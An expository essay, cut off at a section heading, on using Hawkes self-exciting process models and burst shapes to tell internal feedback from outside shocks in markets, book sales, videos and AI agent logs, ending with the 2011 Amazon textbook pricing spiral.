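Suppose n is 0.8 and τ is ten seconds. Each event immediately raises the rate by 0.08 events per second. The increase falls to about 0.03 after ten seconds and to almost nothing after a minute. The area under the curve is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so each event directly sets off 0.8 further events on average. The branching ratio is the area under φ whatever its shape, so a strong reaction that is over in a second can have the same n as a weak one that lasts all day.

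An investigator who has only the times of the events can look for the values of μ, n and τ that would have made those times most probable. This means maximising

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt

The first term is large if the model's rate was high when events happened. The second term penalises a rate that is high all the time. A high n therefore improves the fit if events tend to follow closely on other events.

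The model can explain an event only by the baseline or by earlier events. If anything else makes events cluster and the investigator has not included it in μ, the estimate of φ will include its effect.

### From 0.3 to 0.8 in about ten years

Filimonov and Sornette fitted the exponential version to 24.3 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price between January 1998 and August 2010. The mid-price is the average of the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. They preferred it to the latest trade price, which moves back and forth between the two offers even when neither changes. They fitted the model separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, assuming that μ hardly changes in so short a time.

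Until mid-2000, n stayed around 0.3. It rose to 0.6 by autumn 2002 and 0.7 by the end of 2006, and from 2007 it was between 0.7 and 0.8. The baseline did not rise similarly. Filimonov and Sornette attribute the change to automated trading, which grew over the same years.

They also checked whether n just measured how busy the market was. They kept each day's number of price changes but scattered the changes at random over the day, and the high values of n disappeared. This shows that real price changes bunch together far more than chance would produce, but not that feedback causes the bunching, because random scattering also removes bunching caused by external shocks.

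The model assumes a constant baseline, and it fit poorly even in windows as short as an hour. A standard test of fit rejected it in 0.12% of the 10-minute windows, 12.6% of the 30-minute windows and more than half of the one-hour windows. Filimonov and Sornette attribute this to trading conditions that change within the window.

They then compared the flash crash with 27 April 2010, when the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Greek and Portuguese government debt and US shares fell sharply. The price drop and trading volume were similar to those of 6 May, but n stayed within its usual range. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95 at 2:45 p.m. At 0.72 each outside event leads to about 3.6 events in total, and at 0.95 it leads to 20.

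This comparison is the best evidence in the 2012 study, because n should have risen on both days if the method simply mistook heavy trading for feedback. But the rate of price changes jumped much more abruptly on 6 May, and a constant μ cannot represent an abrupt change inside a window. Timestamps were also rounded to the second, and at the peak there were 194 price changes in a single second. Filimonov and Sornette spread events with the same timestamp at random within that second, so the estimate contains no direct information about reactions that took milliseconds.

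They also suggested that n might give early warning, since it had already risen above its usual range at about 2:30, when the trading rate was still growing much as it had on 27 April. But the top of that range was the 95% quantile, which n exceeds in one ordinary window out of twenty, so a single alarm before a single crash is weak evidence that n gives early warning.

### A memory that lasts for months

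Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, changed the kernel and the length of the window. An exponential kernel has a single memory time, but some traders react within milliseconds and others over days. So they used a power law instead, in which the extra rate falls off roughly as 1/u^1.15, quickly at first and then very slowly. To capture the slow part, they joined the trading hours of successive days into two-month records. They also corrected for the daily pattern of busy trading in the morning and late afternoon and quiet trading at lunch.

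With these changes, n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Researchers call this value *critical* because above it cascades can grow without end. But the shortest reaction time fell steadily over the period, at roughly the pace of computer speeds doubling every 18 months.

Hardiman and colleagues could also explain why the earlier study had found a rise. They simulated markets in which n was 1 throughout and only the shortest reaction time shrank, then analysed them in 30-minute windows with an exponential kernel. Their estimates of n rose much as they had in the 2012 study. With a power law of this kind, the share of the kernel's area beyond a time T is (τ₀/T)^0.15, where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time. The share beyond 30 minutes is 32% if reactions start after one second, but 16% if they start after a hundredth of a second. A 30-minute window therefore misses less of the feedback as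 trading speeds up, and n appears to grow.

If the branching ratio n is exactly 1, however, the average rate μ/(1 − n) can be finite only if μ is zero, which would mean that no price change ever comes from outside. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, caution that the result holds only if a Hawkes process describes the market exactly. Fitting this model to a more complicated mechanism might make the mechanism look critical when it isn't.

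The length of the memory is also hard to believe. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) replies to Hardiman and colleagues by working out what such a kernel implies. If reactions start after one second, 5% of the price changes that an event directly sets off would come more than 489 trading days (about two years) later.

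### Independent events that look like feedback

The main objection in that reply concerns the baseline. The objection is easy to follow using a shortcut that Hardiman and Bouchaud proposed, which needs only event counts. The investigator divides the record into windows of equal length, counts the events in each, and calculates F, the variance of the counts divided by their mean. Independent events at a constant rate give F = 1. Feedback raises F by making events come in cascades.

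If the windows are long enough to contain whole cascades, F equals the average squared cascade size divided by the average cascade size. At n = 0.9, cascade size has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so its average square is 30² + 10² = 1,000, and F is 100. The general formula is F = 1/(1 − n)², which gives

n ≈ 1 − 1/√F

For F = 100 this returns 0.9, as it should.

Now suppose the bearings supplier hides its stock count, so the ten purchasing agents can no longer affect one another. Each agent orders only when its own factory needs bearings. The factories alternate between busy and quiet shifts, and together the agents place an average of 150 orders in a busy shift and 50 in a quiet one. An investigator has the times of all the orders but doesn't know about the shifts.

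The mean is 100 orders per shift. The variance of a count of independent events equals its mean, so chance contributes 100 to the variance on average. The swing between shifts adds 50² = 2,500. F is therefore 2,600/100 = 26, and the estimate of n is 1 − 1/√26 ≈ 0.80. The investigator would report that 80% of the orders were reactions to other orders, when the true figure is zero.

| Average orders in quiet and busy shifts | F | Estimated n | True n |
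|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 | 2 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50 and 150 | 26 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 500 and 1,500 | 251 | 0.94 | 0 |

More data makes this worse. The last two rows have the same proportional swing, but with ten times as many orders the random variation is smaller relative to the swing, so the estimate of n moves closer to 1. An investigator who knows about the shifts can avoid this problem by calculating F separately for busy and quiet ones, which gives F = 1 and n = 0 in both cases.

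Filimonov and Sornette showed that a full fit, which uses the exact times and not just counts, can make the same mistake. For every trading day from 1998 to 2012, they generated independent events at that day's average rate of price changes. They joined these artificial days into two-month records and fitted a Hawkes process to them, as Hardiman and colleagues had done with the real data. The estimates stayed close to 1 for almost the whole period, even though no event influenced another. The real market's daily activity varies by a factor of two to five within two months, which is more than enough to produce this effect.

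The usual test of fit did not reject these false results, so a model can fit well even when the investigator has left out an outside influence.

An external shock can be miscounted as internal feedback. On 18 September 2007 the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75%, when investors had expected 5%, and trading surged within moments. Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the pattern of an average day, so a surge far above that average counted largely as internal feedback, even though its cause was known to be external.

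Filimonov and Sornette simulated several other faults in the data, and all of them pushed n upwards.

| Simulated record | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events, recorded in one-second batches that the analyst spreads over a millisecond | 0 | 0.86 |
| Two stretches with different feedback, joined together | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two stretches with baselines 40% apart, joined together | 0.5 | 0.9 |
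| One gap in a hundred replaced by a very long one | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The last error appears only with power-law kernels, which are flexible enough to fit a long silence as if it were a slow reaction. Exponential kernels are hardly affected.

One of their criticisms is less convincing. For March and April 2001, they found that the best fit gave an n of 0.08, while a poorer fit gave 1.1, close to what Hardiman and colleagues had reported. Hardiman and Bouchaud replied that the better fit describes little more than how the exchange bundled its messages. Hardiman and Bouchaud seem to be right, because in that fit nearly all reactions are over within a millisecond, and Filimonov and Sornette themselves show that timestamps from those years could be wrong by hundreds of milliseconds.

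### Letting the baseline move

Short windows cut off slow feedback and make the estimate of n too low, while long windows mix busy and quiet periods and make it too high. The obvious fix is to use long windows but let μ vary over time.

Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, did this for the E-mini and for the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar. They had already used the approach in 2019 to reject n = 1. Their procedure starts with a guess at the baseline and n, then calculates the probability that each event came from the baseline. If the rate at that moment was 0.25 events per second and the baseline contributed 0.05 events per second, the probability is 20%. Adding up these probabilities gives a better estimate of the baseline and n, and the procedure repeats until the estimates settle. A statistical penalty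 keeps the estimated baseline from bending more often than the data justify.

Once μ could vary, n hardly depended on the length of the window and was usually well below 1. Wehrli and colleagues also found that the error in n from assuming a constant baseline is small in windows of up to two hours but can reach 0.3 in windows that span days. This supports the short windows used in 2012 and counts against the two-month records used in 2013. Sornette took part in both the original study and the later ones, so they are not independent. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (Luo, Sornette and Lera, 2024) adds that a constant baseline has produced the same false appearance of criticality in earthquake models.

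A flexible baseline can also cause the opposite error, an estimate of n that is too low. If μ follows every rise and fall in the number of events, it absorbs real feedback and the estimate drops towards zero. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) uses a version of this trade-off in its proofs. It removes the slowest part of the kernel and adds enough baseline to keep the average event rate the same, which lowers n. It can therefore be very hard to distinguish slow feedback from slow changes in outside conditions using only the event times.

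Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found this problem in eight heavily traded US stocks. The total n changed with the level of detail in the baseline, and two standard criteria for choosing that level selected different ones. The area under the first second of the kernel stayed stable, and so did the area under the first ten seconds unless the baseline was very finely divided. Lee recommends reporting these two areas instead of the total. They measure fast feedback without depending on an arbitrary choice of baseline, but they can't be used to determine whether a market is critical.

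Lee also found that the public price feed adds false feedback to the data. Suppose buyers offer $20.00 for a stock, sellers ask $20.01, and both prices rise by a cent. The new buying price often reaches the feed from one exchange about half a millisecond before the new selling price arrives from another, so the feed records a single market move as two changes. About half of all recorded changes were artefacts of this kind, and they roughly tripled the fitted estimate of feedback occurring within one second.

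The branching ratio, n, can also change during a record. Sornette simulated records in which n was usually 0.65 but rose to 1.35 in brief episodes, for an average of 0.79. A fit that assumed a constant n typically returned 0.96, and in 86% of the records it could not rule out n = 1. Some markets that seemed permanently near-critical may therefore have been calm markets with short runaway episodes. A surge in the baseline can look like such an episode, but when Sornette's fit allowed for both explanations, it misclassified an outside surge as feedback less than 1% of the time. This accuracy depends on knowing roughly how long the memory lasts.

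Wehrli and Sornette (2022), in *Classification of flash crashes using the Hawkes(p,q) framework*, let both the baseline and n vary around flash crashes in futures, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and found no pattern common to all the crashes. In related work, they let the baseline vary and estimated that n still came close to 1 at the low point on 6 May 2010. The finding that feedback was unusually strong that day has therefore held up better than the claim that markets are always critical.

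The simple methods are still in use. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies the shortcut based on F to company failures and gets about 0.99, both before and after filtering out economic cycles longer than a year. The filter does not remove shorter outside influences, and even a modest one is enough to push the estimate close to 1 when the counts are large (see the table of shifts). *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports about 0.80 for data messages from the exchange that trades the E-mini. This number is similar to the 2012 result, but the memory time is 167 millionths of a second, far too short to have been visible in the earlier data.

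### What carries over to agent logs

A log of agent actions is also a list of event times, so an investigator can fit the same model to it. The timestamps have to be more precise than the agents' reaction times. This is much easier for agents that take seconds or minutes to act than for trading programs, provided that the clocks of different companies agree. Batching is a bigger danger, because if many agents run every five minutes, their actions arrive in bursts, and n can come out high even if no agent looks at what another has done. The investigator also has to decide what counts as one action, since a single purchase may leave a request, a retry and a confirmation in the log, much as one price move left two entries in Lee's data.

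Agent logs could solve the problem of the varying baseline better than market data. Nobody has a complete list of the news that reached traders on a given day, but a company that runs agents can record the instructions, alerts, scheduled jobs and service failures that reach them from outside, and feed these into the model as known inputs. *Hawkes processes in finance* (Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy, 2015) describes a version of the model with several kinds of event, in which a separate kernel measures how strongly each kind excites each other kind. Treating outside inputs as one kind and each agent's actions as another would show which agents tend to set off which others.

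Estimating this much detail takes a lot of data. A model with one kind of event and an exponential kernel has three parameters, but Filimonov and Sornette count 210 for ten kinds, so ten agents would need a very long record. Estimating n alone also takes many events. Even if an investigator knew which action set off which, the standard error of n would be about √(n/N) for N actions. An estimate of 0.9 from ten actions would have a standard error of 0.3. It would take about 360 actions to bring the error down to 0.05, which is barely enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1. Most agent incidents will probably be too short for that, unless the log also covers a long period of normal operation.

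Even a large log with accurate timestamps doesn't settle whether earlier orders caused later ones. Lee points out that excitation in these models means only that earlier events help to predict later ones. If ten agents read the same false report and act on it after different delays, their orders arrive one after another, as they would in a cascade. An investigator who leaves the report out of the model will attribute the later orders to the earlier ones.

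Epidemiologists can check this kind of estimate against contact tracing, in which health workers find out who infected whom. Sornette applied his method to the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. He estimated that patients in the worst phase of hospital transmission infected 3.9 others on average, and that those who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected fewer than one. Contact tracing matched his estimates. The equivalent for agents is a log of what each one read before it acted. An investigator can use the log to rule out influence where an agent never saw another's action, and use the timing only for the remaining cases.

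## Price jumps with news and without

An investigator who can't see what each agent read may have little more than a curve of activity that rises to a peak and falls. In 2004, Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues argued in *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks* that the shape of this curve shows where the burst came from. An outside shock should produce a sudden peak and a fast decline. A burst that builds up inside the group should accelerate towards its peak and then decline more slowly, almost mirroring the rise. Researchers have since tested this on books, online videos and share prices, where they could also check whether any news came out at the time. Averages over many bursts fit the idea quite well, but single bursts are much harder to classify.

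### Two bestsellers in June 2002

On 4 June 2002 the *New York Times* recommended *Strong Women Stay Young*, a health book by Miriam Nelson. The next day the book jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth place on Amazon in less than 12 hours. Sales of *Heaven and Earth*, a novel by Nora Roberts, peaked at the end of the same month without any such article. They grew slowly and then declined about as slowly, over roughly four months.

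Amazon kept its sales secret, so Sornette and colleagues estimated them from the ranks (a book ranked 1,000th sells about a tenth as many copies as one ranked 10th). They modeled the sales as a Hawkes process, in which each purchase makes further purchases more likely for a while. The direct reaction to a purchase or a news story fades as 1/t^(1+θ), where t is the time since that event and θ is between 0 and 1. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function of a social system* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) describes the three kinds of burst that follow from this model.

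| Origin of the burst | Branching ratio n | Before the peak | After the peak | Day 10 as a share of day 1, if θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock, weak feedback | Well below 1 | No growth | 1/t^(1+θ) | 5% |
| Outside shock, strong feedback | Close to 1 | No growth | 1/t^(1−θ) | 20% |
| Internal build-up | Close to 1 | Mirror image of the decline | 1/t^(1−2θ) | 40% |

With weak feedback, few readers persuade anyone else, so sales after the shock follow the direct reaction. Sales decline more slowly when feedback is strong, because readers persuade other readers, who persuade more. This slower decline lasts for a time proportional to 1/(1−n)^(1/θ), after which sales fall as 1/t^(1+θ) again. At θ = 0.3, it lasts about 200 times as long when n is 0.9 as when n is 0.5.

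The third exponent takes one more step. Let K(t) be the total response, including all later generations, at time t after a single push from outside. Near n = 1 it falls as 1/t^(1−θ). A peak without any large shock has to come from many small pushes that happened to fall close together. Given that the peak occurred, the expected surplus of pushes at a time u before it is proportional to K(u), and at time t after the peak each of them still contributes K(t + u). Adding them up gives

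A(t) ∝ ∫ K(u) K(t + u) du ∝ 1/t^(1−2θ)

where u runs from zero to infinity and θ has to be below ½. The decline is slower because the pushes had been spreading through the network long before the peak. The same calculation for times before the peak gives the same curve, which is why the burst is symmetric.

Whether there is a build-up before the peak indicates what started the burst. After a sudden peak, the speed of the decline indicates how strong the feedback was. Sales of Nelson's book fell roughly as 1/t^0.7, which matches the second row of the table. An outside shock started that burst, but according to the model, most of the later buyers found the book through other buyers rather than the newspaper.

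Sornette and colleagues found about 1,000 sales peaks and kept the 138 whose decline closely followed a power law. The exponents formed two clusters, with medians of 0.75 and 0.45, close to the 0.7 and 0.4 that the model predicts for θ = 0.3. Peaks with a sudden rise tended to have the larger exponent, also as predicted. But they excluded 86% of the peaks, many of which had complicated histories, and they call the distinction "murky" for most individual books. In *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, Deschâtres and Sornette relaxed the criteria to include 270 peaks. The exponent after sudden peaks then dropped to 0.54, while the exponent after gradual ones stayed at 0.40, so the gap shrank by about half.

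### Publicity that lasts for weeks

Sales of two books, a *Star Wars* book and Stephen King's *Wolves of the Calla*, broke the pattern. They grew slowly, as if from an internal build-up, but fell quickly, as if after an outside shock. Deschâtres and Sornette traced both cases to publicity. Advertising for the *Star Wars* film had lasted weeks or months, and King's publicity ran from the announcement of a major literary award in September 2003 to the ceremony in November. The cause was external in both cases but spread out over time, so an investigator who looked only at the rise would have wrongly concluded that it was internal.

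Crane and Sornette's own illustration has the same weakness. They contrast internet searches for "tsunami", which shot up at once after the disaster of December 2004, with searches for "Harry Potter movie", which grew until the film came out. They attribute that growth to word of mouth, but the film's release was scheduled, and advertising may have produced some of the growth, as it did for *Star Wars*.

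Crane and Sornette mainly used the daily views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had few views or views that fluctuated at random. Crane and Sornette divided the other 500,000 or so into three groups by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day, which was at least 80%, between 20% and 80%, or at most 20%. The most common exponents in the three groups were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which match all three predictions if θ is 0.4.

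That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a video that gets nearly all its views on one day must have declined quickly. A better test is whether the decline after the peak predicts the growth before it, and it did. Videos with exponents near 0.2 had grown much more before their peaks than the others. But the study doesn't compare the three groups with a record of which videos YouTube had featured on its pages, so it shows that the bursts come in the predicted shapes but not that each shape had the predicted cause.

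### Large moves on quiet days

Financial markets allow a more direct check, since news services record when each story came out. The question became pressing after share prices collapsed in October 1987 without obvious economic news. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) compared monthly US share returns from 1926 to 1985 with surprises in dividends, industrial production, interest rates and other economic measures. These surprises explained about a fifth of the variation in returns, or roughly a third with more generous methods. The market's reactions to 49 major political and world events were also mostly fairly small, though it fell 6.62% on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. Many of the largest market moves came on days without major news.

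Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues repeated the comparison minute by minute in *Stock price jumps* (2008). They called a price change a jump if it was more than four times the average one-minute change over two hours. In 163 US stocks over seven months, they counted 177,674 jumps but only 6,443 news items about the companies. Even if each news item had caused a separate jump, news would explain less than 4% of the jumps.

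They then considered news that affects many companies, such as a change in interest rates. They assumed such news had come out whenever about 10% of the stocks jumped in the same minute. This explained 13% of individual jumps, and adding jumps shared by one industry raised the figure to 21%. Large trades didn't explain the jumps either. At the level of single trades, extreme price changes and extreme volumes coincided about as often as they would by chance.

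Other researchers have found a closer connection with news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tend to come shortly after information arrives. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues found a considerably stronger relationship with prices when they used text analysis to pick out relevant news by type and tone. A jump "without news" may therefore have followed news that the researchers failed to recognise.

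Larger jumps are more likely to have news behind them. According to *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010), the number of jumps above a given size s falls as 1/s^4 without news but only as 1/s^2.7 with news. Each doubling of the size thus multiplies the odds that a jump has news by about 2.5. Jumps with news would outnumber those without only at about 60 times the normal one-minute change, which is far too large to observe in the data. Still, a researcher who counts only very large jumps will find news behind a larger share of them than one who also counts moderate ones.

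Newspapers, by contrast, give a reason for most large moves over a whole day. Baker, Bloom and colleagues had trained readers go through next-day articles about every daily move of at least 2.5% in the US market since 1900 for *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021). In 17% of the 1,179 cases, the journalists gave no reason. The share of unexplained moves fell from about 35% to 10% over 90 years, and Baker and colleagues attribute much of this to better economic statistics and more professional reporting. If they are right, many of the unexplained moves of the 1930s probably had causes that nobody could identify at the time.

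But journalists can also find a reason where there is none. In a small random sample of days without a large move, 57% of the articles offered an explanation. Matching jumps to news by time can also link a jump to news that didn't cause it. Joulin and colleagues found that a news item only doubled the chance of a jump in the following two minutes, so about half of the jumps in those minutes would have happened anyway.

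### 1,073 bursts with news and 105,607 without

Marcaccioli and colleagues combined the two approaches by using news to label price bursts as external or internal, then testing whether the two groups had the predicted shapes. Their data covered 300 New York stocks, minute by minute, from January 2015 to January 2020.

They measured each one-minute price change in units of the stock's recent volatility (the typical size of its price changes), adjusted for the time of day. They counted any change above 4.36 units as a jump. If price changes followed a bell curve, this threshold would produce one false jump per stock about every hundred days. They found 258,671 jumps, or 0.7 per stock per day.

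Jumps bunch together, so the aftershocks of one could be mistaken for the build-up to the next. Marcaccioli and colleagues therefore merged jumps into a cluster when the gap between them was so short that independent jumps would come that close less than 5% of the time. This left 197,197 clusters, most of them single jumps. They grouped news stories in the same way, using Bloomberg articles that named the company in the title.

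A cluster counted as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after the start of a group of stories. The minute before allows for traders who saw the news early and for clocks that disagree. To remove the effects of general economic news, the study excluded clusters that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 of the 300 stocks. It also excluded clusters within 100 minutes of another in the same stock. Of the 106,680 clusters that remained, 1,073 were news-related.

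This 1% is not an estimate of the share of jumps that have outside causes, because companies publish most of their important news when the market is closed, and the filters removed the events most likely to reflect news about the whole economy.

The average shapes differed as expected. Without news, volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before the first jump, and waiting orders near the current price became slightly scarcer in the last 15 minutes. With news, hardly anything changed beforehand. Marcaccioli and colleagues fitted power laws to volatility on both sides of the jump.

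| | Exponent before | Exponent after | Predicted exponent after, if θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With news | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| Without news | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Joulin and colleagues had also found a larger exponent after news in older data, about 1 compared with ½ without news. Once the effect of the news had passed, volatility was lower than before the news, perhaps because the news had resolved something traders were unsure about.

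The data do not fully match the model. Bursts without news should be symmetric, but the extra volatility was about two and a half times as large one minute after the jump as one minute before. As one explanation, Marcaccioli and colleagues suggest that a fair number of these bursts did have outside causes, which their news database missed. The formulas also assume that n is close to 1, which Wehrli and colleagues dispute for markets, so Marcaccioli and colleagues treat the formulas only as a convenient description of the curves.

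Someone investigating one incident needs to know how well the method sorts single bursts, more than how the average burst behaves. Marcaccioli and colleagues tested this on clusters of at least two jumps whose curves they could fit reasonably well, 321 with news and 5,461 without. They used the two exponents and the asymmetry of each curve to calculate a score for how likely the burst was to be news-related. In pairs with one burst of each kind, the news-related burst had the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The result was 72% on bursts they had held back from the fitting.

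A score of this quality might classify about two thirds of each group correctly. It would label 214 of the 321 news bursts as external, but also about 1,820 of the 5,461 others, so only about one in ten bursts labeled external would have matching news. The true accuracy could be better or worse, since some of the bursts "without news" probably had news that the database lacked. Either way, a classification this weak can only supplement other evidence about a single incident.

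### Sorting jumps without a news feed

If the news labels are unreliable, one can group bursts by shape first and look at the news afterwards. Aubrun, Morel and colleagues did this in *Riding Wavelets* (2024) with 37,452 jumps in 301 US stocks from 2015 to 2022, using the hour before and the hour after each jump. A *wavelet* is a short ripple laid over a curve to measure how strongly the curve varies at a given moment and time scale. Each wavelet has a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part gives zero if the curve is symmetric around the jump, so it measures how lopsided the burst is. They described each jump with 42 wavelet-based numbers, then used a standard statistical technique to find the combinations of these numbers that differed most between jumps.

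Three of these had a clear meaning. The most important was whether volatility was higher before or after the jump, which the earlier studies had also used. The second was mean reversion, where the price reverses, for example rising before and during the jump and falling straight afterwards. The third was trend, where the price moves in the same direction before and after the jump, with the jump itself going either with or against that movement.

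Mean reversion might help to identify jumps without news. *Stock Returns After Major Price Shocks*, which uses analysts' reports as a sign of information, finds that large price moves accompanied by information tend to continue, while those without it tend to reverse. Aubrun and colleagues similarly found mean reversion on average, except among jumps with the most strongly external shape. But an overreaction to real news can also reverse, so a reversal doesn't rule out an external cause.

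The first direction also revealed "anticipatory" jumps, which the simple theory doesn't include. Volatility rises before these jumps and quickly dies away afterwards. Aubrun and colleagues suggest that some are internal bursts that traders soon recognise as meaningless. Others may come from scheduled announcements, when traders are active while they wait and lose interest once the news proves dull. Both explanations predict much the same volatility curve.

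About half of the jumps had more volatility afterwards than before, which would make them external. Yet only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item. Missing news data explains some of this gap. The largest shared jump in the data involved 248 stocks in the same minute on 24 September 2019, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. Aubrun and colleagues say their news labels miss events of this sort.

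Contagion could account for more of the gap. Suppose one oil company's shares jump for no outside reason, and traders in other oil shares react. Each of the other shares then shows a sudden peak without build-up, as if news had arrived. Whether the first jump counts as an external shock depends on whether the investigator is studying one of those shares or the whole sector. A company that has only its own agents' logs would face the same ambiguity, because a sudden peak could come from a false report or from another company's agents.

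Aubrun and colleagues argue that contagion of this kind is common. They found 2,534 *co-jumps*, in which at least two stocks jump in the same minute. In 20% of these, every stock had a symmetric or anticipatory shape, although three quarters of that 20% involved only two stocks. Many of the largest co-jumps looked external on average but contained at least one stock with a clear build-up. They suggest that this stock jumped first and its jump acted as news for the others. The number of co-jumps also falls with size roughly as expected from contagion with a branching ratio near 1. The version published in 2025, *Identifying new classes of financial price jumps with wavelets*, still concludes that a significant fraction of co-jumps come from contagion.

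The evidence from the largest co-jumps is weaker than it seems. Scores for single stocks are noisy, and the more stocks a co-jump contains, the lower its lowest score will be by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of 100 will typically lie about 2.5 standard deviations below their average, even if all 100 stocks reacted to the same news. A large co-jump is therefore likely to contain a stock whose jump seems to have built up internally. The sizes of co-jumps don't settle whether the cause was internal either, because outside events may also vary widely in how many companies they affect. Nobody can check with one-minute data whether the supposed first stock moved first.

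Bouchaud, in *Why do prices jump?*, favours the explanation that jumps come from a feedback loop among market makers. When prices become volatile for reasons they don't understand, market makers offer worse prices or withdraw their orders. Each trade then moves the price further, which adds to the volatility. The model predicts that volatility rises before a jump, and the data show this rise. But after reviewing the news comparisons and the wavelet results, Bouchaud concludes that "we are still not sure" why prices jump. He and his colleagues are now studying individual orders, which might show who moved first.

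### Agents that work to a timetable

The rule that internal bursts decline more slowly than external ones depends on a long memory, in which a few people react days or weeks after the rest. Deschâtres and Sornette point out that if reactions fade exponentially, both kinds of burst decline in the same way. If reactions fade faster than exponentially, internal bursts decline faster than external ones. An agent that checks a website every ten minutes, and responds to a change at the next check or not at all, has no long memory, so a slow decline would not be evidence of an internal build-up.

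The agents' timetable also distorts the rise in orders. Suppose the ten agents that buy bearings each check the news every ten minutes, but at different minutes. They would see a false report that appeared at 9:00 one after another, and their orders would arrive steadily until 9:10, with no sudden peak even though the cause was entirely external. If they instead all checked the stock count at the same times, a chain reaction in which each round of orders provoked a larger one would appear as a series of separate spikes. An investigator who looked only at the minutes around the largest spike would see a sudden burst with no build-up.

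In the original example, orders might well have accelerated until the warehouse ran out of bearings at 9:06 and then stopped. That pattern resembles an anticipatory jump, and the sudden stop would leave no decline to measure. The method would probably also miss the outside trigger, because the trigger directly produced only one order.

An operator can at least measure how its own agents react. *Response Functions to Critical Shocks in Social Sciences* notes that in a linear system, where the response is proportional to the shock, the response to a known outside shock is enough to predict what internal bursts will look like. A company could send its agents a harmless test alert, record how their activity rises and falls, and use that curve instead of the power laws from books and videos. The prediction would fail for agents whose response changes abruptly at a threshold, as the overloaded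 server's does.

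## Pricing algorithms whose prices rise together

If agents follow fixed rules, an outsider can sometimes work out the whole feedback loop from their public behavior. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in April 2011 for two Amazon sellers who were asking millions of dollars for the same textbook. It is usually much harder to tell why several sellers' prices are high, so economists who study pricing algorithms have turned to experiments. They force one algorithm to cut its price, or hide one seller's prices from another, and see what changes.

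### A $23.7 million book about flies

In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes two sellers whose prices for new copies of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly* rose together. The book was out of print, and Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

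One full cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, an increase of about 27%. If the spiral started at $100 (the real starting price is unknown), the number of cycles k needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 follows from

100 × 1.268ᵏ = 23,698,656, so k = ln(236,987) / ln(1.268) ≈ 52

At one cycle a day, the spiral would have begun in late February and run for more than seven weeks before anyone stopped it.

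We can check the rules against Eisen's figures. Applying the two factors in turn to profnath's first price, five times in all, gives $3,536,674. Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day. The check is only partly independent, because he worked out the factors partly from these same prices, but the pattern then held for another week.

A surge in demand is unlikely to have left used copies at $35.54. The end of the spiral is even better evidence of feedback. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed the price after it peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's copy cost $106.23, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, 1.270589 times as much. This resembles a natural experiment, because one seller abruptly changed its price and the other's moved by the predicted amount.

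Neither rule alone would have produced the spiral. If profnath had kept its price at $100, bordeebook's would have stopped at $127.06. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy, so it charged enough to buy one from profnath if a customer ordered it.

### Four explanations for a high price

The booksellers' prices kept rising by the same factor each time, which revealed the rules that set them. More often, prices settle at a high level and stay there, which can have several explanations. All the sellers may face the same shock, such as more expensive crude oil or a rise in demand. They may use pricing software from the same supplier. Their algorithms may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Or each seller may keep its price high because a rival would match any cut.

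A shared shock, a shared supplier, and a design flaw in an algorithm that both sellers use are all common causes, although a supplier that passes data between its customers can also create feedback. Only the threat of retaliation requires the sellers to react to each other.

Economists judge how high a price is by comparing it with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, no seller could earn more in the current period by changing its own price alone. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of all the firms would charge. A price above the competitive level doesn't prove collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that economists use "collusion" to mean a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices high. Competition law typically targets only explicit agreements between firms.

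### Forcing one algorithm to cut its price

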